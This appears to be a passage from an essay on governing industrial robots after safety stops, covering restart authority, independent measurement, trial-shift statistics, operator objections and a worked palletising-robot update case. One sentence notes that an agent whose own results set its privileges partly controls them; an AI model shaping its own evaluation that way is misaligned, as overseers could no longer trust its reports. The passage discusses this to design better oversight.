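US offshore law offers a precedent. After workers use their stop-work authority, work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the imminent danger is gone, according to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*. Naming one person avoids the confusion over command that occurred on the Deepwater Horizon. But the rule doesn't list the evidence this person needs, and it only requires a written record "as soon as practicable", which could be after the restart. A factory should require the record before the restart, and the person it chooses to authorise restarts shouldn't answer to the production manager. Night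 shifts need a deputy with the same power, or the supervisor will end up making the decision.

Some of the evidence must come from outside the machine. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent whose own results decide how much it may do has partial control over its own privileges. For a robot, someone should therefore measure the stopping time with a separate instrument instead of reading it from the controller's log.

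A trial shift is useful but gives only limited evidence. The palletising robot handles 5,760 boxes in eight hours. If no faults occur, we can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about one in 1,900 boxes, or roughly three faults per shift.

Eide and Holt ask for much more before a robot can earn one of the higher levels of autonomy in an institution such as a care home. It must work at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs one every 100 hours on average would still pass about 9% of the time by luck. Eide and Holt present these thresholds as proposals that have not been validated empirically. Counting interventions also gives a plant a reason to discourage them. If an operator stops the robot in good faith, it could lose its status and she could become unpopular.

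Eide and Holt propose returning a suspended machine to service gradually. At first, people confirm each important action before the machine carries it out. They then supervise the machine during a trial period, after which auditors examine the cause and the repair. Eide and Holt want this route to be as clear as the route to suspension, because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

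### Should the person who stopped the machine have a veto?

A mechanic who has locked off the energy supply has something close to a veto over restarting the machine, since normally only she may remove her own padlock. This makes sense because she is physically inside the machine. The case for giving the operator a veto too is that she may be the only person who saw what went wrong, and her stop is useless if a supervisor can restart the robot as soon as she looks away.

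But she may not be able to judge whether the fault is gone, for instance if it lies in a stopping time that she can't see. A veto would also expose her to pressure from everyone waiting for the line to restart, and to blame if she gives in and somebody gets hurt. Her shift also ends at two in the afternoon, which may be before anyone has found the cause.

Giving the operator a right to delay the restart is better than giving her a full veto. She states her reason, and the robot stays halted until the safety officer has answered it in writing. If she finds the answer inadequate, she or her safety representative can appeal once to someone more senior outside production, whose decision is final. Her information is then considered, but she isn't responsible for certifying the robot.

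### The palletising robot, from unease to restart

Suppose the plant's permission for the palletising robot covers version 41 and any update that changes only the path, as long as the top speed stays within 5% of the audited 1.0 metre per second. The manufacturer has labelled version 42 a path change, so the robot starts at six on Monday.

The operator sees at once that the arm is faster and now carries boxes along the side next to the walkway. After about three boxes, a change detector confirms that the speed is up 20%, and the permission lapses. The fallback controller puts down the box, parks the arm and ignores the start button. The operator adds her own reason to the record: a box that came loose on this path could land on the walkway.

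The supervisor sends the boxes to another line. The safety officer blocks further updates, stops the robot from sending training data and checks whether he can restore version 41. The gripper, box sizes and data formats haven't changed, so he restores it and times ten stops. Each takes 0.3 seconds or less. The operator's objection doesn't apply to the old path. The robot restarts on version 41 at 6:40, about 480 boxes behind.

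The manufacturer finds the same increase in speed at other plants and stops distributing version 42. On Wednesday evening, the safety officer tests that version on site with the area closed off. The longest stop takes 0.34 seconds, and the extra 0.04 seconds makes the light curtain 64 mm too close. The operator was right about the boxes too. A box that comes loose a metre above the floor at 1.2 metres per second travels about 54 cm sideways before it lands, and the new path passes within 40 cm of the walkway.

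The plant moves the light curtain back by 100 mm and puts up a solid panel beside the walkway. The operator reads the safety officer's answer and asks whether he tested the heaviest box. He hadn't, so he runs the test and finds that the arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop with that load. This stopping time requires 80 of the extra 100 mm, and she has no further objection. He signs a permission that names version 42, the curtain's new position and a top speed of 1.2 metres per second. On Thursday at six, the robot starts its first supervised shift with the new version.
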